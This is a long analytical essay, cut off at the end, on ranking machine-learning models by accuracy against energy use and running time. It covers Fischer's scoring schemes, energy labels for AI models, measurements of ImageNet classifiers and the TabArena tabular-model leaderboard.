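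Using the same bins for every measure also gives accuracy less influence. The reference accuracy on MNIST is 93.6%, so a perfect classifier would have an accuracy index of only 1.07, whereas ridge regression has an energy index of 3.9 and a parameter index of 35. Bins wide enough to separate methods by energy will put most of the good classifiers in the same accuracy bin, so the differences between them are lost before any weighting.

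The grade is a weighted median. Quality has a third of the weight, so the other two groups can together override it. If quality had more than half, it would determine the grade alone whenever its three measures agreed. A small change in the weights can therefore leave the grade unchanged or change it substantially.

The complexity group decided the result on MNIST. Without it, quality and resources would have equal weight, and ridge regression's good scores for energy and time would no longer outweigh its poor accuracy. But the number of parameters, the file size and the FLOPs matter mainly because they tend to correlate with time and energy, which the researchers had already measured. The number of parameters and the file size also measure nearly the same thing, and together they have more weight than energy.

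Top-5 accuracy causes a smaller distortion. Half of the datasets have only two classes, and on these any method that ranks the classes should get a top-5 accuracy of 100%, however good or bad its predictions are. Fischer and colleagues used top-1 accuracy instead for methods that don't give a probability for each class, so those methods can score lower even when their predictions are just as good.

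### Later versions of the scoring

The group has since replaced the reference, the median and the bins. *Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning* (Fischer, Liebig and Morik, 2024) presented a general framework for reporting results, and *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Fischer, 2025) describes it in full. The reference on each measure is now the best value any method has achieved, so indices run from 0 to 1. The overall score is a weighted mean of the indices. By default, the best fifth of the methods get an A, the next fifth a B and so on.

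This removes the arbitrary choice of a reference, and a large gap in accuracy now counts for more than a small one. But the mean can still favour a poor method. With equal weights on accuracy and energy, the four invented methods from the first section score 0.97 for C, 0.59 for B, 0.52 for D and 0.51 for A. As with accuracy per joule, the dominated method D ranks above A. The letter grades also depend on which methods are compared. Some method always gets a grade of A, even if all of them are weak, and a method's grade can fall when better ones are added.

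Fischer suggests in the dissertation that a logarithmic index might suit some measures better. Each doubling of energy use would then lower a method's score by the same number of points. Under the current index, C loses half of its energy score when its use rises from 2 J to 4 J, while A loses only 0.01 when its use rises from 100 J to 200 J.

*MetaQuRe* (Fischer, Wever and Buschjäger, 2024) followed the original hundred experiments with 8,000, running the same ten methods on 200 tabular datasets and four machines: a workstation, an older desktop, a laptop and a small NVIDIA computer with an ARM processor. Support vector machines and random forests most often had the highest accuracy. Naive Bayes, which did not win on any of the ten datasets in 2023, most often had the best overall balance, followed by ridge regression.

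The change of winner doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the newer comparison includes the resources used in training, which are very low for naive Bayes. The scoring and most of the datasets are different too. The best choice also depended on the machine. When trained on one dataset of voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease, k-nearest neighbours came much closer to the most frugal methods on an Intel processor than on the ARM one.

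*MetaQuRe* also includes a program that uses a dataset's characteristics to predict which of the ten methods will suit it. The methods it chose were about as accurate as the models from automated systems that search through many candidates, and took a fraction of the energy to find. The ten methods don't include gradient-boosted trees, a newer option that TabArena covers.

### Energy labels for AI models

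The researchers wanted people without technical training to use the grades, so they printed them on labels like those on household appliances. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed two of the labels to 16 people with varying experience of AI. Most thought the labels were useful, especially for decision-makers who aren't experts, but there were misunderstandings. Trust also depended partly on who issued the label.

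Other groups took up the idea. *GAISSALabel* (2024) is a web tool that evaluates models and produces similar labels. The AI Energy Score from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives one to five stars for the energy a graphics card uses on a particular task. The score excludes accuracy, so high accuracy can't offset high energy use, but buyers have to look up accuracy elsewhere.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports an experiment with 365 participants in which labels showing energy use multiplied the odds of choosing a small language model over a large one by more than 12. Those who chose the small model were also less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect. If a label can change choices this much, a grade like the A on LFW Pairs could do real harm.

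*Right Model, Right Task* (Qu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label that would avoid such cases. Only models that reached a required level of capability on a type of task would receive a grade, from A to G, for their carbon emissions per successfully completed task, counting emissions from failed attempts. A minimum of 60% on LFW Pairs would have excluded both the winner and the reference.

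To illustrate the benefit, Qu and colleagues estimated emissions from generative AI in 2025 under different ways of choosing a model. Choosing by energy efficiency alone would produce 30.2 million tonnes of CO₂, because weak models would fail and users would have to try again or switch to a stronger one. Choosing the most energy-efficient model that could do the task would produce 16.9 million tonnes. Both figures depend on rough assumptions about which tasks people need done, and the proposal still lacks agreed capability levels.

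No such label is compulsory for AI models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (November 2026) called for the leading providers to publish figures that outsiders can verify for each type of task.

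## ImageNet: the energy use of 1,200 image classifiers

ImageNet is larger than any of the ten classic datasets. Its benchmark version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for checking accuracy. In the annual ImageNet contest, the best program's top-5 error fell from 28% in 2010 to less than 4% in 2015, and researchers kept judging new image classifiers by their ImageNet accuracy for years afterwards.

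Many of these classifiers are free to download, so anyone with a graphics card can measure their energy use without training them. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), who had earlier tested the power sensors in NVIDIA's cards, measured 1,200 classifiers in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, the largest measurement of its kind at the time. They used two graphics cards and two software stacks (the programs that turn a model into instructions for the chip). They also looked for the best batch size (the number of images the card processes at once) for each model. The inputs were random numbers instead of photographs, since most classifiers do the same arithmetic whatever a picture shows.

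Yang and Armour (2025) presented *The Hidden Joules* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and described their study as the largest evaluation of its kind.

### What ten times the energy buys

The first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%, the second raised it to 87%, and the third to 90%. The gains shrink more slowly when measured as the share of remaining mistakes removed. The error rate fell from 60% to 20%, then 13%, then 10%, so the third increase still removed almost a quarter of the remaining mistakes, or 1,500 mistakes on the 50,000 test images.

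"Double-exponential" in the title refers to the fitted curve, on which energy grows as the exponential of an exponential of accuracy. Extending the curve beyond the models that Yang and colleagues measured gives 207 MWh, roughly what 20 American homes use in a year, but this figure only reflects the curve's shape and is not a forecast.

Two formulas can fit the measured models equally well but give very different predictions beyond them. For example, a double exponential through the rounded figures of 80%, 87% and 90% implies that 95% accuracy would take about 3,000 times as much energy as 90%. The same three figures also fit a rule in which each tenfold increase in energy adds three-sevenths as much accuracy as the one before. Under that rule, accuracy never passes 92.25%, however much energy is used. A new design could also move the whole curve, and then neither formula would apply.

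Single models can be far from the trend. In *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025), two older designs, VGG and ResNet, were about as accurate as DenseNet and DPN but used a fraction of the energy. Settings and hardware also matter. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the hyperparameters of five models, running time and energy were strongly related to each other but only weakly related to the models' performance. del Rey, Cruz and colleagues compared pairings of vision models and graphics cards and found that a better match could save up to 81% of the training energy with a loss of less than 2% in F1 score.

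### The goldfish objection

Yang and colleagues object to ranking the 1,200 models by accuracy per joule, because a program that labels every image "goldfish" could come first. It would be right about 50 of the 50,000 test images, or 0.1%, and use almost no energy. It would rank above a model with 80% accuracy if it used less than 1/800 of that model's energy.

A minimum accuracy excludes the goldfish program, but the ratio then favours whichever model is just above the minimum. If the 80%, 87% and 90% models use 1, 10 and 100 units of energy, their ratios are 80, 8.7 and 0.9. With a minimum of 75%, the 80% model wins by a factor of nine. With a minimum of 85%, the 87% model wins by slightly more. The choice of minimum largely determines the winner, and picking the model that uses the least energy above that minimum would give the same results.

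### A score that depends on its scale

Yang and colleagues propose a different score, based on a model's weighted distance from an ideal model that is always right and uses no energy. With weight w on accuracy, it amounts to

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × (100 − energy).

Accuracy is in per cent, but energy in the printed formula runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the energy used by the most energy-hungry model. The table shows scores for three invented models at w = 0.5, first on the printed scale and then with energy running from 0 to 100, like accuracy.

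| Accuracy | Energy, as a share of the maximum | Score, energy from 0 to 1 | Score, energy from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 94.50 | 45.00 |
| 87% | 1% | 93.50 | 93.00 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 90.00 | 89.95 |

On the printed scale, the entire range of energy use is worth half a point of the score, the same as one point of accuracy. The 90% model therefore beats the 87% model even though it uses 100 times as much energy, and it keeps its lead unless the accuracy weight is below about 0.25. On the wider scale, the 90% model comes last, and the 87% model beats it at any accuracy weight below 0.97. The first section described the same problem with units, where the same formula gave a different winner in joules and in kilojoules.

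Yang and colleagues introduced the score to promote energy efficiency, but the printed version hardly does so. The printed scale may be a mistake, and their web application for comparing models may well use the wider scale.

Even the wider scale barely separates models that use little energy. The 80% model needs a tenth of the energy of the 87% model but gains only 0.45 points for it, because the scale is set by the model that uses the most energy. Adding a model that used ten times as much as that one would shrink the differences between the other models' energy scores to a tenth. The logarithmic index that Fischer suggested for his own grades would avoid this.

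### Whether the energy order is stable

A ranking by energy is useful only if it holds on other people's machines. Between the two graphics cards, with the same software, Spearman's rho was 0.994. Between the two software stacks, on the same card, it was 0.935. Both numbers look close to 1, but on a long list the difference is considerable. With n models and no ties,

average squared shift in position = (1 − rho) × (n² − 1) / 6.

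For 1,200 models, taking the square root gives a typical shift of 38 places between the cards and 125 places between the software stacks, about three times as many. This is probably because a software stack can be well tuned for one design and badly tuned for another, as with the runtimes on the Jetson board, while a faster card helps most designs.

The energy difference behind a shift of 125 places depends on how close the models are in energy use. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range, 38 places would mean a difference of about 25%, and 125 places a factor of two. Real models cluster, so the true differences are probably smaller. A tenfold difference between two models should persist after a change of software, but a 30% difference may not.

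Graphics cards from one manufacturer are also quite similar. Nauen and colleagues measured speed instead of energy, on a wider range of hardware. The correlation (rho) between models' speeds on a data-centre card and a gaming card was 0.96, but it was only 0.75 between the data-centre card and a laptop's CPU. EfficientFormerV2, which combines two kinds of network, was one of the slowest models on the data-centre card and one of the fastest on the CPU.

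### Why testing one image at a time favours large models

A graphics card does thousands of calculations in parallel. A small network working on a single image occupies only part of the chip, but the idle part still draws power. A large network fills more of the chip even with one image, so it wastes less. Roughly,

energy per image = fixed energy per batch / batch size + energy for the arithmetic.

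Suppose each batch uses a fixed 1 J, and the arithmetic for each image uses another 0.02 J in a small model or 1 J in a large one. With one image per batch, the small model uses 1.02 J per image and the large one 2 J, about twice as much. With 100 images per batch, the small model uses 0.03 J per image and the large one 1.01 J, about 34 times as much.

*Green MLOps to Green GenOps* has direct evidence of idle capacity. On the more powerful of its graphics cards, the smaller models took nearly the same time to process a set of images, whatever their size. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, found the same problem in a language model, Gemma 3, which produced 38 times as many tokens per joule when they raised the batch size from 1 to 831. The best batch size was smaller than the largest that fitted into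 the card's memory, so finding it requires a search. They also found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced more tokens per joule on a laptop without a graphics card than on any of the machines that had one.

Yang and colleagues removed this handicap for small models by choosing the best batch size for each model. Their ranking suits someone sorting a large archive of photographs. A test with single images would be more realistic for a robot that has to react to each camera image as it arrives, and the small models' lead would be narrower.

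### The dispute over FLOPs

Counting a model's arithmetic operations (FLOPs) is easier than measuring its energy use, but researchers disagree about whether the count is a good proxy. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, found no strong correlation between FLOPs and energy use. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues later found one of 0.26 for networks classifying CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories.

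Much of the disagreement comes from how fully each study used the graphics card. According to Yang and colleagues, Henderson's team tested just over 20 models with a batch size of one. At that size, the fixed energy per batch makes up a large part of the total, and it depends little on the amount of arithmetic. At the best batch size, arithmetic accounts for most of the energy, so FLOPs predict energy use much better.

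The CIFAR-10 networks processed images in batches of 64, but each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, so a whole batch has about as many pixels as 1.3 ImageNet photographs at the usual size of 224 by 224. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks left part of the GPU, a powerful A100, idle. Their results for the seven networks on the Pareto front fit this explanation. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 76%, but the network that used the most energy per image used only 14% more than the one that used the least.

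Correlations also tend to be higher when the models differ enormously, as the 1,200 ImageNet classifiers do, and lower when a search program proposes 200 variants of one basic design. The variants also differed in whether they used pooling, a step that shrinks the image between layers. Pooling reduces computation without changing the number of learned parameters, which helps explain why their parameter count had a correlation of −0.12 with energy.

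Running time correlated much better with energy use on CIFAR-10, at 0.79. Part of that correlation came from how dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues calculated energy. They used CodeCarbon, which assumed that the computer's memory drew a constant 94 W, so part of each energy figure was running time multiplied by 94 W.

Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) published FLOPs, time and energy for each model in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, which makes it a useful test case. They trained seven designs on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with two P100s, which are older graphics cards, and measured energy with the cards' own sensors. The correlation between FLOPs and energy was 0.85.

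| Model | Billions of FLOPs per image | Training time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.113 | 3,847 s | 0.137 kWh |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.433 | 5,584 s | 0.287 kWh |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.772 | 7,858 s | 0.457 kWh |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.139 | 10,640 s | 0.611 kWh |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.727 | 9,935 s | 0.833 kWh |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.911 | 38,304 s | 2.579 kWh |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.701 | 32,680 s | 3.026 kWh |

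Ranking the seven models by FLOPs gave the same order as ranking them by energy use, but FLOPs were a poor predictor of how much energy each model needed. ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32, with almost the same number of operations. Cortes and colleagues attribute the difference to a type of convolution that needs a lot of data from memory for each calculation, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

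Running time was the worse of the two stand-ins for energy when ranking these models, although it did better on CIFAR-10. It put two of the 21 pairs in the wrong order. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny took 17% longer to train than ViT-B/16 but used 15% less energy, because the two cards together drew an average of 242 W, compared with 333 W for ViT-B/16.

The correlation of 0.85 also depends heavily on ViT-B/16, which has almost four times as many operations as any other model in the table. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.79, although FLOPs still rank the remaining six models in the correct order. A correlation coefficient is therefore a poor guide to whether FLOPs will rank models correctly.

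The accuracy figures from the same experiment are hard to believe. EfficientNet-B0 supposedly reached 97.15% top-5 accuracy with ten training photographs per category, higher than the roughly 93% its inventors reported after training on the full dataset. Cortes and colleagues rate EfficientNet as the best balance of accuracy and energy, but their testing method needs to be checked before that conclusion is accepted.

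Idle capacity is still a problem on newer hardware. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 cards, and also names GPU utilisation as a cause of differences in energy use. FLOPs are good enough to tell a very large model from a very small one on a busy card. Energy has to be measured directly if two models are within a factor of three of each other, or if a model leaves the card half idle.

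### Vision transformers trained alike

The downloadable models differ in training data and recipe as well as design, so a model may be accurate for its energy use because of better training. Nauen and colleagues removed this difference by training every model themselves. Most of their models are variants of the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and compares each patch with every other.

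All the models first trained for 90 passes through ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, and then for 50 passes through the usual ImageNet data. Training them all the same way changed the accuracy ranking, even without counting cost. The small ViT had a published accuracy of 79.8%, and EfficientMod-S, a later design, had 81.0%. With the same training, the ViT reached 82.5% and EfficientMod-S 80.2%.

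The plain ViT stayed on the Pareto front for inference speed, training time and memory use during training, but not for memory use during inference, where models that combine a transformer with convolutions did best. Most of the rival designs try to avoid comparing every pair of patches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 196 patches of the usual size, and Nauen and colleagues conclude that this is typically too few for the savings to show.

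A model that used 384-by-384-pixel images ran at a quarter to half the speed of the best low-resolution model with the same accuracy. Using a bigger model was nearly always a more efficient way to gain accuracy than using bigger images.

The four measures don't include energy. A fast model usually uses less energy than a slow one, but the power figures from the P100 cards suggest that a ViT can draw considerably more power than a convolutional network. A ViT's energy advantage may therefore be smaller than its speed advantage.

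The front also depends on the processor. On the laptop's CPU, the two smaller ViTs stayed on it, but the larger ViT-B dropped out and four models that were off the front on the graphics card joined it, including EfficientFormerV2 and EfficientMod. Nauen and colleagues still describe the front as largely the same on both processors.

### The same models on other pictures

Nauen and colleagues also trained the models on three more datasets, of cars, flowers and places. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.93 for flowers, 0.83 for places and 0.71 for cars. The Pareto front for speed and accuracy stayed largely the same.

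Some models' rankings changed a lot between datasets. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 used as a reference, ranked 35th of 47 on ImageNet, almost seven points behind ViT-B, but tenth on cars, where it was slightly more accurate than ViT-B. CaiT-S tied for first on ImageNet but was third from last on places. It scored more than five points below models that had matched it on ImageNet, so something may have gone wrong in its training on places.

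The accuracy ranking also changes from one test set to another, without any new training. Researchers have built alternative test sets for ImageNet that keep its categories but use other pictures, such as drawings or photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Yang and colleagues included five of these besides the original. They measured energy on random inputs, so each model has one energy figure for all six test sets and the energy ranking stays the same.

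This limits how the Pareto front can change. Suppose model P uses less energy than model Q and is more accurate on the original test set, so P dominates Q. If Q is more accurate than P on drawings, P no longer dominates it there, and Q may join the front. But Q can't dominate P on any of the six test sets, because it always uses more energy.

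## TabArena: accuracy against running time on 51 tabular datasets

Most ImageNet classifiers do the same arithmetic for every photograph, so a single energy figure describes each model fairly well. Tables vary much more, and can have a few hundred rows or more than a million. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a property of that case. The usual task is to predict one column from the others, which is called classification if that column holds categories and regression if it holds numbers.

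Gradient-boosted trees were for years the default choice for tabular data. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions about their columns. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. LightGBM and CatBoost, two widely used programs for this, both run on an ordinary processor.

Pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models, need no training on the user's table. Their developers train a neural network once, typically on artificial tables. The user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions. The TabPFN models introduced this approach. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first version could handle about 1,000 rows and the third can handle a million.

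### How TabArena scores a method

For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues manually checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Most of the others were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction task or were otherwise unsuitable. The 51 have between 748 and 150,000 rows (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). TabArena is a "living" benchmark, so developers can keep submitting new models.

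TabArena trains and tests each method on 30 random splits of each small dataset (under 2,500 rows) and nine splits of each larger one. Many methods have three entries on the leaderboard. The default entry uses the settings recommended by the method's developers. For the tuned entry, TabArena tries 200 more combinations of settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out training data. The third entry, "tuned and ensembled", combines the predictions of several of these models. The leaderboard gives each entry's training and prediction times per 1,000 rows.

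Accuracy is harder to summarise, because the datasets use three different error measures that can't be averaged. TabArena therefore compares methods in pairs on each split and turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

| Elo gap | Chance that the higher-rated method wins |
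|---|---|
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A random forest with default settings always has a rating of 1000. The other ratings depend on which methods and datasets are in the comparison, so ratings from different versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable.

Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena's other main measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over the datasets, so a lower score is better. If a method has an error of 0.20 on a dataset and the best method has 0.15, the first method's improvability on that dataset is 25%.

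Elo and improvability can rank models differently. *LimiX-2* (2026) lists results for two pretrained models, Causilo and TabFM, on the 38 classification datasets. Causilo has a slightly higher Elo (1767 to 1759), but its improvability is 11.0%, against 7.5% for TabFM, which means TabFM is closer to the best result on average.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes the official leaderboard as of 16 November, when it had 109 entries from 59 models. LimiX-2-1016, a pretrained model, ranked first with an Elo of 1998, followed by Kumo-Tabular with 1971. Neuralk-AI's own Seldon ranked fourth with 1904, though its margin of error overlapped with those of the three entries above it. The top 12 entries all used default settings.

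The formula gives Seldon a 37% chance of beating LimiX-2-1016, but Seldon won 32% of their direct comparisons. A rating summarises a method's results against all the other methods, so it only approximates the result against any one of them.

Models built only from trees are now far behind on Elo. In the September results in *LimiX-2*, the highest-ranked of them was tuned and ensembled LightGBM, in 22nd place out of 94. It had a rating of 1405, compared with 1963 for LimiX-2, so it should win only about 4% of comparisons between the two.

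Among the ten best entries in November, the median time to predict 1,000 rows also varied widely, from under 0.1 s to over 8 s. Seldon and the smaller Seldon-Mini, which ranked seventh, were both on the Pareto front of Elo and prediction time, so each was faster than every higher-rated entry with a reported time. LimiX-2-1016 has the highest Elo, so no entry can beat it on both measures, however slow it is.

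For training time, Neuralk-AI reports only Seldon-Mini on the front. Seldon also drops off the prediction-time front on the 13 regression datasets, where Inpriora is both faster and more accurate.

Newer models have displaced other former leaders by beating them on both accuracy and running time. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) measures running time as training time per 1,000 training rows plus prediction time per 1,000 test rows. The model beat TabFM by 84 Elo points in a tenth of the time. It also beat AutoGluon 1.6, which trains and combines many kinds of model, by 130 points in a fifth of the time. In the September results, TabFM had been fifth and this version of AutoGluon eighth.

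### Whether tuning counts as a cost

For a tuned entry, TabArena's training time includes training every model tried in the search for the best settings, but only the chosen model is used for prediction. Lennart Purucker's *New LBs*, a set of results from around the benchmark's launch, shows how much the search adds to training time. The times below are medians per 1,000 rows on the 38 classification datasets.

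| Entry | Elo | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1574 | 2,466 s | 1.50 s |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1537 | 382 s | 1.49 s |
| TabICL, default | 1530 | 8.7 s | 1.74 s |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1479 | 1,373 s | 0.56 s |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1469 | 1,373 s | 0.07 s |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1463 | 382 s | 0.25 s |
| CatBoost, default | 1454 | 5.7 s | 0.08 s |
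| LightGBM, default | 1198 | 1.8 s | 0.12 s |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |

TabM is a neural network that trains on each table from scratch, and TabICL is an early pretrained model.

Tuning multiplied CatBoost's training time by 240 but raised its Elo by only 15 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons against its own default version. LightGBM gained 265 points from tuning and another 74 from ensembling. CatBoost leads LightGBM by 256 points with default settings, but LightGBM leads by 58 after tuning and ensembling, so their order depends on whether the user is willing to spend the extra computing time.

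The entries on the front also change depending on whether training time or prediction time is measured. For training time, default CatBoost and default TabICL are on the front. Tuned CatBoost is far from it, because TabICL has a higher Elo and trains in less than 1% of the time. For prediction time, tuned CatBoost is on the front, but TabICL is not, because the TabM ensemble is more accurate and slightly faster.

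An hour of tuning is easier to justify for a bank that will use the model to score millions of loan applications than for a researcher who analyses a table once. TabArena's 200 settings are enough to show what a method can do at its best, but a user may get most of the gain from far fewer.

Neither time column includes the pretraining of TabICL or its successors. Developers pretrain a model once for all its users, so the share for any one table may be small. Still, the comparison includes the time LightGBM spends searching over settings but omits the pretraining that makes such a search unnecessary.

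### How much slower the pretrained models are

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, including patient records, gene activity and candidate drugs. The table gives results for some of the 21 models that could handle every type of task. The training times cover only the final model, not the search for settings.

| Model | Type | Mean rank | Training per 1,000 rows | Prediction per 1,000 rows |
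|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 8.0 | 1.4 s | 24.2 s |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Pretrained | 8.0 | 4.3 s | 76.3 s |
| TabM | Neural network | 8.2 | 23.8 s | 0.42 s |
| CatBoost | Trees | 9.1 | 3.9 s | 0.046 s |
| LightGBM | Trees | 10.0 | 6.2 s | 0.020 s |
| Ridge regression | Linear | 11.2 | 0.04 s | 0.003 s |

LightGBM takes a hundredth of a second, to the nearest power of ten, to predict 1,000 rows. TabICLv2 takes 1,200 times as long, and RealTabPFN-2.5 takes 3,800 times as long. The difference in accuracy is much less clear, because Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten best-ranked models, which include LightGBM.

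If training and prediction times are added together, as Prior Labs does, the gap almost disappears. TabICLv2 takes 25.6 s and LightGBM 6.2 s, a factor of four. This total assumes that a user predicts as many rows as the model was trained on. With 1,000 training rows, TabICLv2 saves 4.8 s in training but loses about 0.024 s on each prediction, so it finishes first only if there are fewer than about 200 rows to predict. If LightGBM had to try 101 settings at 6.2 s each, the break-even point would rise to about 26,000 rows. (Both figures assume that the times grow in proportion to the number of rows.)

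The gap is also much smaller on TabArena. In the launch results, TabICL took 15 times as long to predict as default LightGBM. In November, the fastest of the top ten took less time than LightGBM had at launch. The gap is smaller partly because the newer models are faster and the biomedical tables are unusually wide, with up to 39,969 columns.

The way TabArena runs LightGBM probably also contributes to its longer time there than in TabBioMed. Each TabArena entry averages the predictions of eight models trained on overlapping parts of the data. An eighth of LightGBM's 0.12 s is 0.015 s, close to the figure in TabBioMed.

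The running times are also hard to compare because they come from different hardware. At launch, Erickson and colleagues ran the tree models on an eight-core Intel processor and the pretrained models on an NVIDIA L40S graphics card. Later submitters have used their own machines, so a model can look faster just because its developer has a newer card. TabArena records the hardware but not the energy used, and its time front can't replace an energy front.

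Pretrained models can also shift work between the training and prediction time columns. A model like TabPFN has to process the training rows again for each batch of predictions unless it caches the results the first time. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 can predict new rows in well under a second with a cache. Caching hardly changes the total work for a single batch, but it saves a lot of time for a user who makes predictions all day.

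Times per 1,000 rows poorly predict running times on very large tables. Above 128,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows also doubles the time per 1,000 rows. TabArena's median doesn't reflect this because only 15 of its 51 datasets are medium-sized and the rest are small.

### Small, medium and large tables

Trees have done better on the 15 medium-sized datasets, which have 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, than on all 51. In *TabPrep*, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) gave LightGBM extra columns calculated automatically from the existing ones. Some were ratios or products of two numeric columns. Others replaced a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome for that category in the training data.

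On all 51 datasets, the extra columns brought tuned LightGBM close to the pretrained models of the time. On the medium-sized datasets, it beat both AutoGluon's combination of many models and the pretrained TabPFN-2.5 with extra columns of its own. More rows make it easier to tell whether a new column is useful or only looks useful by chance. The columns increased the median training time of a single LightGBM model sixfold, far less than the 200-fold increase from tuning.

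That lead may not have lasted. Prior Labs reported in May 2026 that TabPFN-3 dominated the Pareto front of improvability and running time on the same 15 datasets, and several models have since overtaken TabPFN-3 on the full leaderboard. The earlier result still shows that model rankings can depend on data preparation, which TabArena had left out.

Dataset size also affects the ratings through missing results. TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training rows, and at launch it had no results of its own on 12 of the 38 classification datasets. TabArena filled the gaps with the random forest's scores. The tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 came first on eight datasets, more than any other entry, but ranked only 11th by Elo, so the overall ranking would have misled someone with a small table.

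No model was best on all the biomedical datasets either, and 19 of the 21 models, including a single decision tree, came first or tied for first on at least one. The overall winner depends on the measure. TabICLv2 has the best mean rank, TabDPT the best mean score and tuned RealTabPFN-2.5 the highest Elo. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that simple methods such as linear models were more competitive when a table had many columns relative to its rows.

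Two artificial tables from Neuralk-AI show how much pretrained models can differ on a single dataset. In the first, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of eight yes-or-no columns are "yes", with 5% of the answers flipped at random. Seldon reached 95.4% accuracy, the best possible on that table, and Kumo-Tabular reached 67.4%. In the second, which has 200 classes, Kumo-Tabular-Medium had the highest accuracy at 67.5%, followed by Kumo-Tabular at 67.3% and Seldon at 65.4%. The 28-point gap between Seldon and Kumo-Tabular on the first table is hard to guess from their Elo ratings, which are 67 points apart. However, Neuralk-AI designed both tests, and real tables rarely isolate one difficulty this way.

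### When the test rows are not a random sample

TabArena splits every dataset at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. But a hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients, and a bank has to predict next year's defaults from past ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such cases. A grouped split keeps all rows from one hospital or customer together, and a temporal split tests only on rows later than the training data.

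Pretrained models were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets and matched the best of the others on another 20%. On the remaining 42 datasets, trees or conventional neural networks were clearly better. Pretrained models seemed to do worse on temporal data, wide tables and columns with many categories, but many of these datasets were also very large. Once the analysis accounted for all these properties, only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training rows had a significant effect.

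The wrong kind of split can change the ranking by itself. On two of the grouped datasets, Kendall's tau between the rankings from random and grouped splits was only 0.49 and 0.60. A user who chose a model by its random-split results could therefore pick the wrong one even if running time didn't matter.

These results cover the pretrained models available in early 2026. Prior Labs has since reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall. Tuned neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but by less than before. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows.

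### Developers who rank their own models

Most of the recent figures come from companies or research groups presenting a new model. In September 2026, TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2 both came first on TabArena in their developers' reports, which was possible because neither report compared the two. Neuralk-AI's Seldon+ ranks first on TabBench, a benchmark that Neuralk-AI built and runs. Seldon+ is not on the official TabArena leaderboard because its weights are not public.

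Some of TabArena's maintainers have an interest in how the models rank. *Beyond IID* discloses that two of the four work for Prior Labs, and that one of those two helped develop TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3. Another maintainer is an author of TabICLv2. Outsiders can check the accuracy figures with the public code and fixed splits, but checking the times is harder because it requires the same hardware. The team's finding that pretrained models lose on large and grouped data is more credible because it goes against their commercial interest.

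## The UCR archive: time-series classifiers that take minutes or weeks

A time series is a list of successive measurements, such as readings from a heart monitor, so the order of its values matters, unlike the order of columns in most tables. A time-series classifier gives each series a label. Researchers test new classifiers mainly on the UCR archive, a free collection named after the University of California, Riverside. The archive grew from 85 datasets in 2015 to 128 in 2018.

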